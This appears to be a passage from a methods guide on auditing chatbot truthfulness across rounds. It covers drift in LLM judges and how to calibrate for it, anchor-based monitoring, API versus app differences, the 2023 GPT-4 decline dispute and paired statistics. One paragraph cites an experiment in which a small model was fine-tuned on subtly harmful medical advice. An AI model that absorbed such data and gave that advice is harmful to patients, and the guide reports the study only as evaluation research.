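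Zhang and Yang describe a judge as a function that weighs several criteria, adds an offset and converts the result to a score. Each of these steps can fail independently of the others.

| Failure | What happens to the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | All move up or down, and the order stays the same | Calibrate the new judge against the old one |
| Order | Some answers overtake others | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
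| Resolution | Nearly all become identical | Don't use the new judge |

The change in Qwen's scoring was mainly a shift in the zero point of its scale. Calibrating on 24 of the selected proposals overcorrected for this shift, but calibrating on 40 or more drawn at random from the pool typically removed about three-quarters of the average gap. Calibration did little to correct the scores of individual proposals. A linear conversion fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how far their scores moved.

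Gemma's change was an order failure. The newer version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. These shifts largely cancelled in the average, so the pool showed little change. A single severity adjustment can't correct both shifts because it moves every score in the same direction.

Rankings change somewhat even when the same version scores the same proposals twice. For the two Qwen versions, repeat scoring changed 24–29% of the top 30% list. Replacing the judge added another 12 percentage points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. An auditor therefore needs a repeat run by each version to know how much of the disagreement is noise.

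Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version scores anything that matters. It uses a small set of examples that includes both clean and flawed ones, and asks three questions in order:

1. Has the judge stopped distinguishing? Reject it if more than half of its scores are the same value, or if it separates clean from flawed examples by less than 0.30 standard deviations.
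2. Has the order changed by more than it does between two runs of the same version? If so, rescore or keep the old judge.
3. Do the two versions disagree about more than 10% of examples at the pass mark? If so, calibrate.

About 24 examples were enough for judges that worked properly, but results close to a threshold needed a larger check. The researchers set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the agreement with their own three pairs is weak evidence. They then froze the rules and tested two new pairs. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and DeepSeek's larger v4 model was more lenient than its smaller one by 0.42. Under these rules, both pairs needed calibration. On the pool of 220, the GPT shift was larger, at 0.73, and the two versions disagreed on pass or fail for 33% of proposals. Calibration reduced that to 19%. The selected set had overstated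 the shift for Gemma and understated it for GPT, which suggests that a small audit is better at detecting a shift than at estimating its size.

All three failures can occur with yes-or-no marks. In an origin failure, the new judge marks more answers as false for every chatbot. A judge with an order failure could report the same 25% rate as before but mark different answers as false, which would change the ranking of the chatbots. A resolution failure brings c and f close together, so the correction formula divides by almost zero.

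Changing the judge's instructions can have similar effects. A reworded prompt with the same meaning partly restored the newer Mistral's range of scores but hardly affected the older version. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) treat a restructured prompt as effectively a new measuring instrument that needs its own check.

### Equal accuracy, different severity

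Auditors might hope to avoid these problems by choosing equally accurate judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax as judges on four datasets, mostly by asking them which of two responses people had preferred. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges, only two showed a significant gain in accuracy after correction for the number of tests, both from replacing the smallest Qwen model with the next size up. No MiniMax release differed significantly in accuracy from the one before it, and the largest gap was 2.2 points.

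The releases still aren't interchangeable in an audit. The two raters in the opening example score 93.5% and 91.3% of answers correctly, a gap of about the same size, yet their reported false-claim rates differ by almost 10 points. This can happen because the two kinds of error offset each other in a false-claim rate, while accuracy adds them together.

Correlations have the same problem. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but one averaged 30 points above them and another 189 points below. On a separate set of English essays, the judges' average scores spanned 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

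Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of versions. All five shifts were larger than chance would explain.

| Change of judge | Average shift in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter, so the direction of one update does not predict the direction of the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its pupils' average fall by 133 points without any change in their writing. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores removed almost all of this decline, leaving an error within about 13 points either way in 95% of trials.

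Calibration improved the scores of individual essays much less, reducing the judges' typical error from 191 points to about 160. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge's calibrated scores still put 26% of essays on the wrong side. These errors matter less for a truthfulness audit that reports only averages than for a school, but an audit should be careful about calling individual answers false based only on a judge's verdict.

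Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. Marks of "false" or "not false" carry much less information than scores out of 1,000. In the blind rescoring example, where 13% of marks changed, an auditor would need about 200 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the 7-point shift.

Repeated scoring by the same judge is no substitute. In Sunkavalli's data, it made scores more stable but no closer to human scores. Yang and colleagues found that a majority vote of five runs of the smallest Qwen judge raised its accuracy on one dataset from 46.3% to only 48.2%, because the runs mostly made the same mistakes.

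Sunkavalli's study also had a judge become unavailable halfway through, when the provider stopped offering Sonnet 4 to accounts like the researcher's. An auditor who relies on a hosted judge should score a common set of answers with the old and new versions of the judge while both are still available.

### Blaming the judge or the system

When a chatbot's score falls, the chatbot, the judge, or both may have changed without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to tell which of them changed, using anchor answers, which are stored responses with fixed human labels. Updating the chatbot doesn't alter these stored answers, so if the judge starts scoring them differently, the judge has changed.

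In Li's system, a cheap judge scores every response in a continuous stream, and a stronger judge scores a sample. A first monitoring process raises an alarm if quality seems to fall. Before monitoring begins, the operator sets aside human-labelled anchor answers and records the average gap between the strong judge's scores and the human labels. In the main set-up, the current strong judge rescores one of the 200 anchors, drawn at random, after every fifth response. A second monitoring process checks whether the gap has moved in either direction from its starting value.

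Both processes work like a series of fair bets. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 2% of sound anchors at the start. The auditor begins with a stake of 1 and bets that the rate has gone up. Each time the judge sees a sound anchor, the auditor multiplies the stake by 5.9 if the judge flags it and by 0.9 if not. If the rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet has no expected gain. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that such a stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor looks. If the rate has risen to 10%, as in the opening example, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 36 sound anchors.

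An ordinary significance test lacks this guarantee when someone repeats it after every new score. Li tested a common version, a z-test on the most recent scores, using streams in which nothing changed. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams, compared with 3% for the betting process.

Li's final step is a rule for assigning blame:

- If neither process raises an alarm, nothing has changed.
- If the anchors raise an alarm before the main process does, or within a set number of responses after it, the judge has changed.
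- If only the main process raises an alarm, or the anchors' alarm comes later than that, the system has changed.

The waiting period is necessary because a harsher judge can set off the main process before the anchors have gathered enough evidence.

Li tested the method on ratings of AI assistants' responses and on summaries of online posts, with 60 simulated runs for each condition. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on the assistants' responses and 50 of 60 on the summaries. It never attributed the change to the system being rated, but that error was unlikely anyway because the new judge was more lenient and the main process checked only for falls in quality.

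A stricter scoring prompt was a harder case for the method because it lowered the scores. With a waiting period of 300 responses, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the assistants' responses and wrongly attributed it to the system in the other 10. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further, the method was correct in all 120 runs.

In half of those runs the system had also become worse, but the rule still counts "judge" as the right verdict. This is defensible because scores from a changed judge can't establish a decline. The verdict doesn't rule out a decline either, so an auditor who gets it has to recalibrate the judge and then re-evaluate the system.

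The method also depends heavily on having enough anchors. With a smaller budget of 50 anchors, one of which was rescored after every twentieth response, it wrongly attributed the change in scores to the system in 48 to 50 of 60 runs where a simulated harsher judge had scored the assistants' responses. Li's anchors are pooled across topics, so the method might not detect that a judge had become stricter only about war. The human labels can also become outdated if the scoring standard changes.

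Detecting the version change on the first dataset took a median of 498 responses, or about 100 rescored anchors. A NewsGuard round of about 300 responses would be over by then. An auditor who works in rounds can instead rescore the whole anchor set before each round and carry the stake over to the next, which keeps the false-alarm guarantee for the whole series.

### Judges that know more

These studies scored research proposals, essays, summaries and general chatbot responses, not the truthfulness of answers about the news, so the sizes of the shifts they found shouldn't be assumed to hold in a truthfulness audit. Their methods apply more easily. Rescoring fixed answers reveals a change in the judge whatever the subject, and error rates are calculated the same way for false claims as for wrong exam answers. It also seems safe to assume that an update can shift a judge's scores in either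 direction.

The closest evidence on factual scoring comes from Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), who compared eight people with 17 fairly small open-weight models as raters of 1,600 news article summaries in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They looked for cases where ratings were still erratic after allowing for the quality of each summary and the severity of each rater. On consistency, which is whether a summary matches the facts in its article, the models' ratings were erratic in 75% of cases and people's in 51%. On coherence, people's ratings were erratic more often than the models'. Agreement between AI judges and people on general quality may therefore be a poor guide to factual scoring.

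Scoring news answers also requires current facts, unlike checking a summary against its article. A judge whose training ended before an election may mark a correct answer about the winner as wrong, much as Grok, in Full Fact's test, denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. A newer judge may therefore give different scores because it has more recent information, and adjusting for the difference as if the judge had become stricter or more lenient would remove a real improvement in the scoring.

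Error rates can help show whether a new judge is only stricter than the old one or is better at telling true answers from false ones. A judge that is only stricter catches more falsehoods but also wrongly flags more sound answers. A better judge should catch more falsehoods without wrongly flagging more sound answers, or wrongly flag fewer sound answers without missing more falsehoods. This comparison requires correct human labels, so a disagreement with the new judge is also a reason to recheck the label.

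Supplying the facts might remove the difference. When Zhang and Yang gave both versions of a judge identical facts about each proposal, the gap narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it at least as much. But the fact sheets covered only about 5% of the defects that reviewers had found, because the researchers had deliberately left out evaluative material. In a truthfulness audit, the fact sheet would state the false claim and the evidence against it, so the judge would mainly have to decide whether the answer repeats the claim. That could make the judge's own knowledge matter much less, but none of these studies tested it.

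Old anchor answers can make a judge that relies on its own knowledge look more accurate than it is on new claims. A model trained in 2026 may have read debunks of every 2025 hoax and grade those anchors almost perfectly, yet know nothing about a hoax that appeared this week. Its catch rate on the anchors would then be higher than its catch rate on new claims, and the correction formula would give too low a false-claim rate for the new round. The auditor can use the stored anchors to check whether the judge has changed, but should estimate c and f from newly labelled answers about the current round's claims.

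## Establishing which system was tested

Truthfulness audits report scores for products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Each product combines a language model with other parts, which can include a system prompt (hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's question), a search tool, a router that chooses between models, and filters that block some answers. Paying subscribers may also get a different model from free users. A developer can change any of these parts overnight without renaming the product, so a higher false-claim rate for ChatGPT does not by itself show that OpenAI's models became less truthful.

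In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of responses. The API was unaffected, so an auditor who used it throughout would have been right to report no decline, even if another auditor had correctly found one in the product. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

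### Claims about models and claims about products

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the chat interface and the API, within seconds of each other. They turned off web search where they could, and otherwise told Gemini not to use it. Across nine benchmarks, including *TruthfulQA*, accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API on average. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both ran through the API.

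An auditor who switched from the app to the API between rounds could therefore report several points of progress that never happened. Rankings also differed between the app and the API, with an average correlation of only 0.52. Adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts to the API requests barely reduced the accuracy gap. Part of the gap may come from the app and the API running different model versions, since developers don't generally reveal which exact version the app uses.

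No standard correction will convert between API scores and chat interface scores, because the gap can go either way. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found that ChatGPT-4o referred people to help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through the API. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was much smaller, and the API version behaved better. The API and the interface can also draw on different web sources. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that 70% of Gemini's API responses combined three or more types of source, compared with 19% of its interface responses.

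| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The model got worse | Both dated versions, run through the API with the same prompts, settings and evidence |
| The product got worse | Both rounds run through the consumer app, with the same subscription tier, location and default settings |
| The product got worse because of its model | A decline in the product, plus a test that swaps only the model |

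OpenAI replied to Full Fact that API results are not the typical ChatGPT experience, which is a good objection to a claim about the product but not to a claim about the model.

### Updates that nobody announces

Developers publish some changes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) lists dated updates and which subscribers get them, so an auditor can save a copy with each round of tests. But other changes surprise even the developer. In 2025, users of Grok on the social network X three times received a version with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

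Chauvin and colleagues also devised a cheap way to detect unannounced changes. They send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the first word fragment of its reply. These fluctuate a little between requests, but a lasting shift means the system has changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training.

The researchers checked 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, at seven of ten providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. A fixed API version is therefore a good but imperfect guarantee that the model stays the same. The method requires an API that returns probabilities, which rules out consumer apps. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and none of the four providers they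 contacted confirmed what had happened.

For an app, the auditor can date a change by running a small, fixed set of questions every day about facts that don't change with the news. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an AI agent at Meta whose models, prompts and tools kept changing. Its developers ran 574 tests in 52 days on a benchmark of 519 questions. A subset of 100 questions, spread evenly across the range of difficulty, estimated the full score to within 2.7 points on average.

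### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known claim that a chatbot had got worse came from *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

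Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test set were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task and that only the default guess had changed.

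They had a similar objection to the programming test, which counted an answer as a failure if it contained anything besides code. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. Nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

Chen and colleagues' revised version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy fell from 84% with the earlier GPT-4 to 51% with the later one. After the researchers removed the text around the code, the share of programs that passed rose from 52% with the earlier model to 70% with the later one. The revised paper therefore showed an improvement in programming, where the first version had shown a collapse, and a smaller decline on primes.

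The remaining decline counts against the view that both versions were only guessing. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, an overall score of 84% means it also recognised about 70% of the composites. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement, since Narayanan and Kapoor left out the easy ones, those with a factor below 30.

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the June version's failure to reason step by step when asked. Another of their tests, in which GPT-4 had to count "happy numbers" (defined by a rule about the squares of their digits), supports this. Without an instruction to reason step by step, its accuracy was 27% in March and 32% in June. With the instruction, it was 84% in March and 35% in June. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it benefited little from the instruction.

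In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argued that a model can have a capability without showing it in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire most capabilities in their long initial training, which developers don't repeat for an existing model. Later fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it can bring out a capability or suppress it. This division still matters for audits, although it was clearer in 2023, before developers built much of a model's reasoning ability in later training.

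A false-claim rate measures a model's behaviour, which can change even if its capabilities don't. Suppose a new version repeats a hoax when asked to summarise the news about it, but debunks the hoax when asked whether it is true. That version can still recognise the falsehood. To show that a capability is gone, an auditor would have to try other reasonable prompts and settings and fail to recover the old performance. The difference is clearest with refusals. GPT-4 answered 98% of opinion-survey questions in March 2023 and 22% in June, but that drop isn't evidence that it lost the ability to pick an option from a list.

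Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this distinction between behaviour and ability does little to help users. Someone who asks for a summary and gets a hoax is misinformed, even if the model might have answered a better question correctly. A decline in behaviour is worth reporting as long as the headline doesn't present it as a loss of ability.

Formatting can also create false progress. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 inside a program that searches Wikipedia, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% between March and June, partly because the March version had found correct answers but written them in a form the program couldn't read.

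### The same model with and without search

Web search was probably the most important change to chatbots between NewsGuard's two August rounds for questions about the news, because it helped chatbots answer questions they would previously have refused and made those answers depend on what was online that day.

An auditor can separate these effects by running the same model without search, with stored search results, and with live search. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) did this in *Retrieved but Not Read* with GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. They collected 225 facts that changed after the model's training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. They asked the model whether statements giving the old or the new value were accurate, and let it reply that it could not verify them.

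| Condition | Verdicts given | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy among verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 345 | 192 | 153 | 56% |
| Stored results | 432 | 387 | 45 | 90% |
| Live search | 443 | 432 | 11 | 98% |

The model is the same in every row, yet its accuracy ranges from little more than 50% to nearly 100%. It gave about 100 more verdicts with live search than without it. The gap between stored and live results reflects differences in the search set-up. The stored results came from another search engine, and the model received the same ten whatever it searched for. The model also opened no page in 54% of live searches, compared with 10% of searches with stored results.

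False claims rose in NewsGuard's audits after the chatbots gained search, but fell sharply in Walters and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is the difference in questions. Each fact in the study had a reliable page that stated its current value, but there may be no reliable page about a hoax that is a few days old.

Search can also make a model worse. On 50 statements that placed athletes at their former clubs, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, accepted 1 without search and 16 of 49 with stored results. For about 70% of the sports facts, the short extracts in the search results still contained the old club. Search helped Gemma 4, which wrongly accepted 25 of 50 statements without it, 14 with it, and none when it received the right page directly. It hadn't opened a page in any of the 14 cases.

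The benefit of search also varies between companies. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked models to predict the ratings that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims. On a score from 0 to 1 that weights the six ratings equally, the search version of GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher than the ordinary one, while Gemini models did worse with search than without. The two GPT-4o versions had different identifiers and dates and may have differed in other ways, so search may not explain the whole gap. PolitiFact's verdicts were also already online, an advantage that neither version would have in an audit of fresh hoaxes.

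To compare models, an auditor should give them all the same search tool, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, does. To compare products, the auditor should leave each with its own. Running an old and a new version under all three conditions helps to locate a decline:

- If the new version does worse without search, the model has changed in what it knows or how readily it guesses.
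- If it does worse only when search is on, even with the same stored results, it has become worse at using evidence.
- If it does worse only with live search, the likely cause is the search tool, or how the model uses it. Testing both versions at the same time rules out changes in the web.

### What to record for each response

Lin recommends that researchers record the provider, model, version, date and settings, and archive the exact prompts and raw outputs. He lists silent updates by providers as a common reason researchers cannot repeat a study. Researchers auditing chatbots with search need to record a few more details.

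| Record | What it helps to explain later |
|---|---|
| Dated model identifier, or the name shown in the app | A new model behind the same product name |
| Website, mobile app or API | Differences between routes |
| Subscription tier, reasoning level, memory, search setting | New defaults, or a different model for paying users |
| Location, language, and time with time zone | Regional versions, and debunks published that day |
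| Exact prompt, including any required answer format | Changes in wording |
| Search queries, results and text of the pages opened | Changes in the web or the search tool |
| Full response with its links | Changes in the raters, through later rescoring |

The answer format can substantially affect a model's measured truthfulness. Walters and colleagues asked for a fixed verdict line at the end of most replies. Without search, this lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's acceptance of false statements by 17.5 points compared with free prose.

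A dated identifier such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" is much more useful than "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", which can point to a new model at any time. But developers retire dated versions too. *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (Digital Matters, 2026) includes the shutdown of GPT-5, the version that NewsGuard listed for ChatGPT in August 2025. After that, few auditors, if any, will be able to run it on new questions. Walters and colleagues ran their tests in August 2026, and by November OpenAI had set a date for removing GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). An auditor who wants an old version as a reference system has to run it on the new questions before it is retired, or choose an open-weight model and keep a copy.

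Consumer apps often show no dated identifier, so the auditor can record only the displayed name and the time, and later match these to the developer's announcements. The search record will usually have gaps too. Walters and colleagues had stored copies of only about four of the ten pages in each set of results. For ChatGPT, an auditor could run the API alongside the app, since the API lists both the pages a search returned and the ones the answer cited. Those results would be only a rough guide to what the app had found.

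### Averages over several companies' systems

Even with a complete record for each chatbot, the average can mislead, because it can rise when most of the chatbots have stayed the same. In this invented example, an auditor tests five chatbots in each round with equally hard questions.

| Chatbot | False-claim rate, round 1 | False-claim rate, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 20% |
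| C | 20% | 20% |
| D | 30% | 60% after an update |
| E | 20% | Not tested |
| F | Not tested | 40% |
| Average | 20% | 30% |

The headline would be that false claims had risen by half. D's update accounts for 6 of the 10 points (30/5), and replacing E with F accounts for the other 4 (20/5). Among the four chatbots in both rounds, the average rose from 20% to 27.5%, entirely because of D. The median stayed at 20%.

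NewsGuard tested the same ten chatbot products in both August rounds, but their false-claim rates changed by very different amounts. Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, according to Axios. Perplexity's rose by 47 points, which alone added 4.7 points to the ten-chatbot average, more than a quarter of the 17-point rise. The average for the other nine still rose from 20% to about 34%, so the increase doesn't depend on Perplexity. Claude's and Mistral's rates didn't change, so "chatbots got worse" is a poor description of the panel as a whole.

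An auditor can avoid most of this confusion by publishing each system's score and calculating the trend only from products tested in both rounds. That average can still mislead if weak products tend to close or drop out, because the remaining products may look better than the market did. It also gives a chatbot with a few million users the same weight as one with hundreds of millions. If D in the example had 80% of all users, the average user's experience would have worsened by far more than the published 10 points.

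## Running an audit that can support a claim of decline

An auditor who wants to be able to say next year that a chatbot got worse has to prepare this year. Developers retire old versions, web pages change and raters leave, so nobody can collect some of the evidence afterwards. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the claim, the measure and the comparison before collecting any data.
2. Fix a core of unpublished anchor questions, and add fresh questions in every round.
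3. Store every response with its settings and sources.
4. Keep at least one old system as a reference, and put the new questions to it.
5. Have the current raters rescore a sample of old answers, mixed blind with the new ones.
6. Whenever the questions, raters, software or settings change, run the old and new versions side by side for one round.

The written plan should specify how refusals count, which rounds the auditor will compare and what size of change is worth reporting. With NewsGuard's figures, a different choice of months or measure could reverse the trend, so an auditor who chooses after seeing the results can pick which trend to report. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), recommends that testers get both the experiments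 and a draft report of results approved before they start work on the model. The draft helps because the auditor has to write the sentence for each possible outcome before anyone knows which one will apply.

The plan should also hold the reasoning level constant. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. If a developer lowers the default reasoning level, an audit may therefore detect a decline that an earlier update caused.

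Anchor questions should stay unpublished because companies fix the failures they hear about. Google told NPR that it had already updated its responses to some of the test queries, and DuckDuckGo said it "continuously" fixes answers that users flag. Journalists have good reason to show companies their failures before publication, so an auditor can share failures on the fresh questions and withhold the anchor questions.

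The audit also needs version numbers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a three-part number whose first part changes when the design changes significantly. A reader who sees version 1.2.0 in one round and 2.0.0 in the next then knows not to treat the two scores as a trend unless the auditor has run both versions together.

### A changeover in practice

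METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a side-by-side changeover from one test setup to another. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to different testing software, so it had to separate the effects of the two changes.

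METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs and compared the results task by task to isolate the software's effect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, and the other three models showed no significant difference. Three models tested on the new tasks got very similar results with both programs. METR concluded that the software explained only a small share of the changes in its estimates.

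The change of tasks mattered more. The estimated horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times GPT-4's on the old scale and 59 times on the new one. If METR had kept its old figure for GPT-4 and tested only GPT-5 on the new tasks, it would have reported a ratio of 25, which is wrong on both scales. The intervals around these estimates are wide, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

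### From 20% to 34%

Suppose a chatbot's reported false-claim rate rises from 20% to 34% between two rounds of 400 questions each. Every question concerns a different claim, so the results are independent. A standard two-proportion test gives a z of 4.5, so a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance. But between rounds, the auditor replaced the questions and the raters, and the developer updated the chatbot.

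The auditor has stored the old answers and can still run the old version, so they can change one thing at a time.

| Raters | Questions | Chatbot version | False-claim rate | Change | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 20% | | |
| New | Old | Old | 24% | +4 | Raters |
| New | New | Old | 33% | +9 | Questions |
| New | New | New | 34% | +1 | System |

For the second row, the new raters score the 400 stored answers. For the third, the old version answers the new questions on the same day and with the same search tool as the new version. The 9 points therefore cover everything that made the new round harder for an unchanged system, such as more convincing hoaxes, a different mix of topics or less reliable reporting online. Only the last point reflects a difference between the two versions.

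The split between questions and raters depends partly on which the auditor changes first. The new raters are stricter by 0.23 logits on the old answers. If they are stricter by the same amount on the old version's answers to the new questions, the old raters would have marked 28% of those answers as false. An auditor who changed the questions first would then attribute 8 points to the questions and 5 to the raters.

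The share attributed to the system can change too. Suppose the new version learned from debunks of last year's hoaxes and would give false answers to 21% of the old questions. An auditor who compared the versions on the old questions would find an improvement of 3 points and attribute 13 points to the questions. The auditor should therefore fix the order of the changes in advance and publish all the rates as well as the split. Changing the system last is best for a claim about present performance, because both versions are then tested on current questions and scored by current raters.

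Using the same raters for both versions also removes much of the raters' bias. Kaplan argues that when an AI judge has the same bias before and after an update, the bias cancels in the comparison unless the model changed only in ways the judge can't detect. But rater errors still shrink the measured gap. If raters catch 95% of false answers and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, a true gap of 5 points between the versions will appear as 4.25 points.

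### An interval for the last step

Both versions answered the same 400 new questions, so the auditor can compare them question by question.

| | New version false | New version not false |
|---|---|---|
| Old version false | 102 | 30 |
| Old version not false | 34 | 234 |

Only the 64 questions where the versions' scores differ affect the result. The change is (34 − 30)/400, or 1 point. Miller gives the standard error of a paired change as √(V/n), where V is the variance of the differences between the two versions' scores on each question. The difference is +1 on 34 questions, −1 on 30 and 0 on the rest, so V is 64/400 − 0.01², or about 0.16. The standard error is √(0.16/400), or 2.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −2.9 to +4.9 points.

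The audit has not shown a decline. If the two versions were equally truthful, chance would split 64 disagreements at least this unevenly about 70% of the time. The audit also hasn't shown that the new version is as good as the old one, because a decline of nearly 5 points is still possible. Kaplan recommends reporting any finding of no change with the size of the change that could still be hidden, so an auditor could write, "We found no clear change in the chatbot's truthfulness. The results are compatible with anything from a 3-point improvement to a 5-point decline."

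The 9 points attributed to the questions are less certain, with a margin of about 6 points either way, because the old and new questions can't be paired. This uncertainty doesn't affect the conclusion about the chatbot.

### How many questions a paired audit needs

Before the round, the auditor can estimate the number of questions from a formula that Miller also gives, here in simplified form:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

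δ is the smallest change the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a change of size δ. With a V of 0.16 and a δ of 0.05, n is 7.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 500 questions. The 400 in the example gave a power of about 70%.

| Smallest change to detect | Paired questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 125 |
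| 5 points | about 500 |
| 3 points | about 1,400 |

Without pairing, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,400 questions in each round, and the result still wouldn't show whether the chatbot got worse or the questions got harder.

Five hundred independent questions require 500 different claims, far more than a hoax monitor can fact-check in one round. If the auditor uses three prompts per claim, and the paired differences have a correlation of 0.05 within a claim, an audit of one chatbot needs about 180 claims. An audit of a panel of ten chatbots needs only about 41, but the result is an average for the panel and can't support a statement about any one product.

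Repeating each prompt also helps an audit detect smaller differences between models. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repetition is more attractive for a hoax audit than for most tests because repeating a prompt takes seconds, while fact-checking another claim may take hours. Someone still has to score the extra answers, though. The *evalci* library can do the power calculation, and it can use simulation when two models tend to fail on the same questions.

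### When some of the evidence is gone

If the old version is no longer available, another system that took part in both rounds can link the two question sets, with a wider margin of error. If no such system exists but the old version's answers survive, the auditor can put the anchor questions to the new version and have one team score both sets of answers. Old hoaxes tend to get easier, so this comparison can support a claim of decline on those questions better than a claim of improvement.

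METR had the same problem with old models. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had previously tested, partly because some were no longer available. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to the test set-up, and called the result a "hybrid" trend. In that trend, the time horizon doubled every 196 days, the same as before. But for the period since 2023, where METR had estimates on both scales, the doubling time was 165 days on the old scale and 131 on the new one. METR was right to publish both results, because the hybrid trend alone would not have shown that the new tasks changed the estimated rate of recent progress.

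Losing the old raters is less serious if the new raters can score the stored answers from both rounds. The old raters' strictness then doesn't affect the comparison, and the two rates are comparable as measures of how the chatbot handled each round's claims. But if the auditor kept only the old verdicts, the auditor can't tell whether a difference between the rates came from the change in raters or from something else.

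Published percentages alone can show that a rate rose, but not why. A reader can calculate that a rise from 20% to 34% is 0.72 logits, and then consider whether harder questions and stricter raters could plausibly add up to that much. In the worked case they account for 0.68 of the 0.72 logits, but a reader could not work this out from the two percentages.

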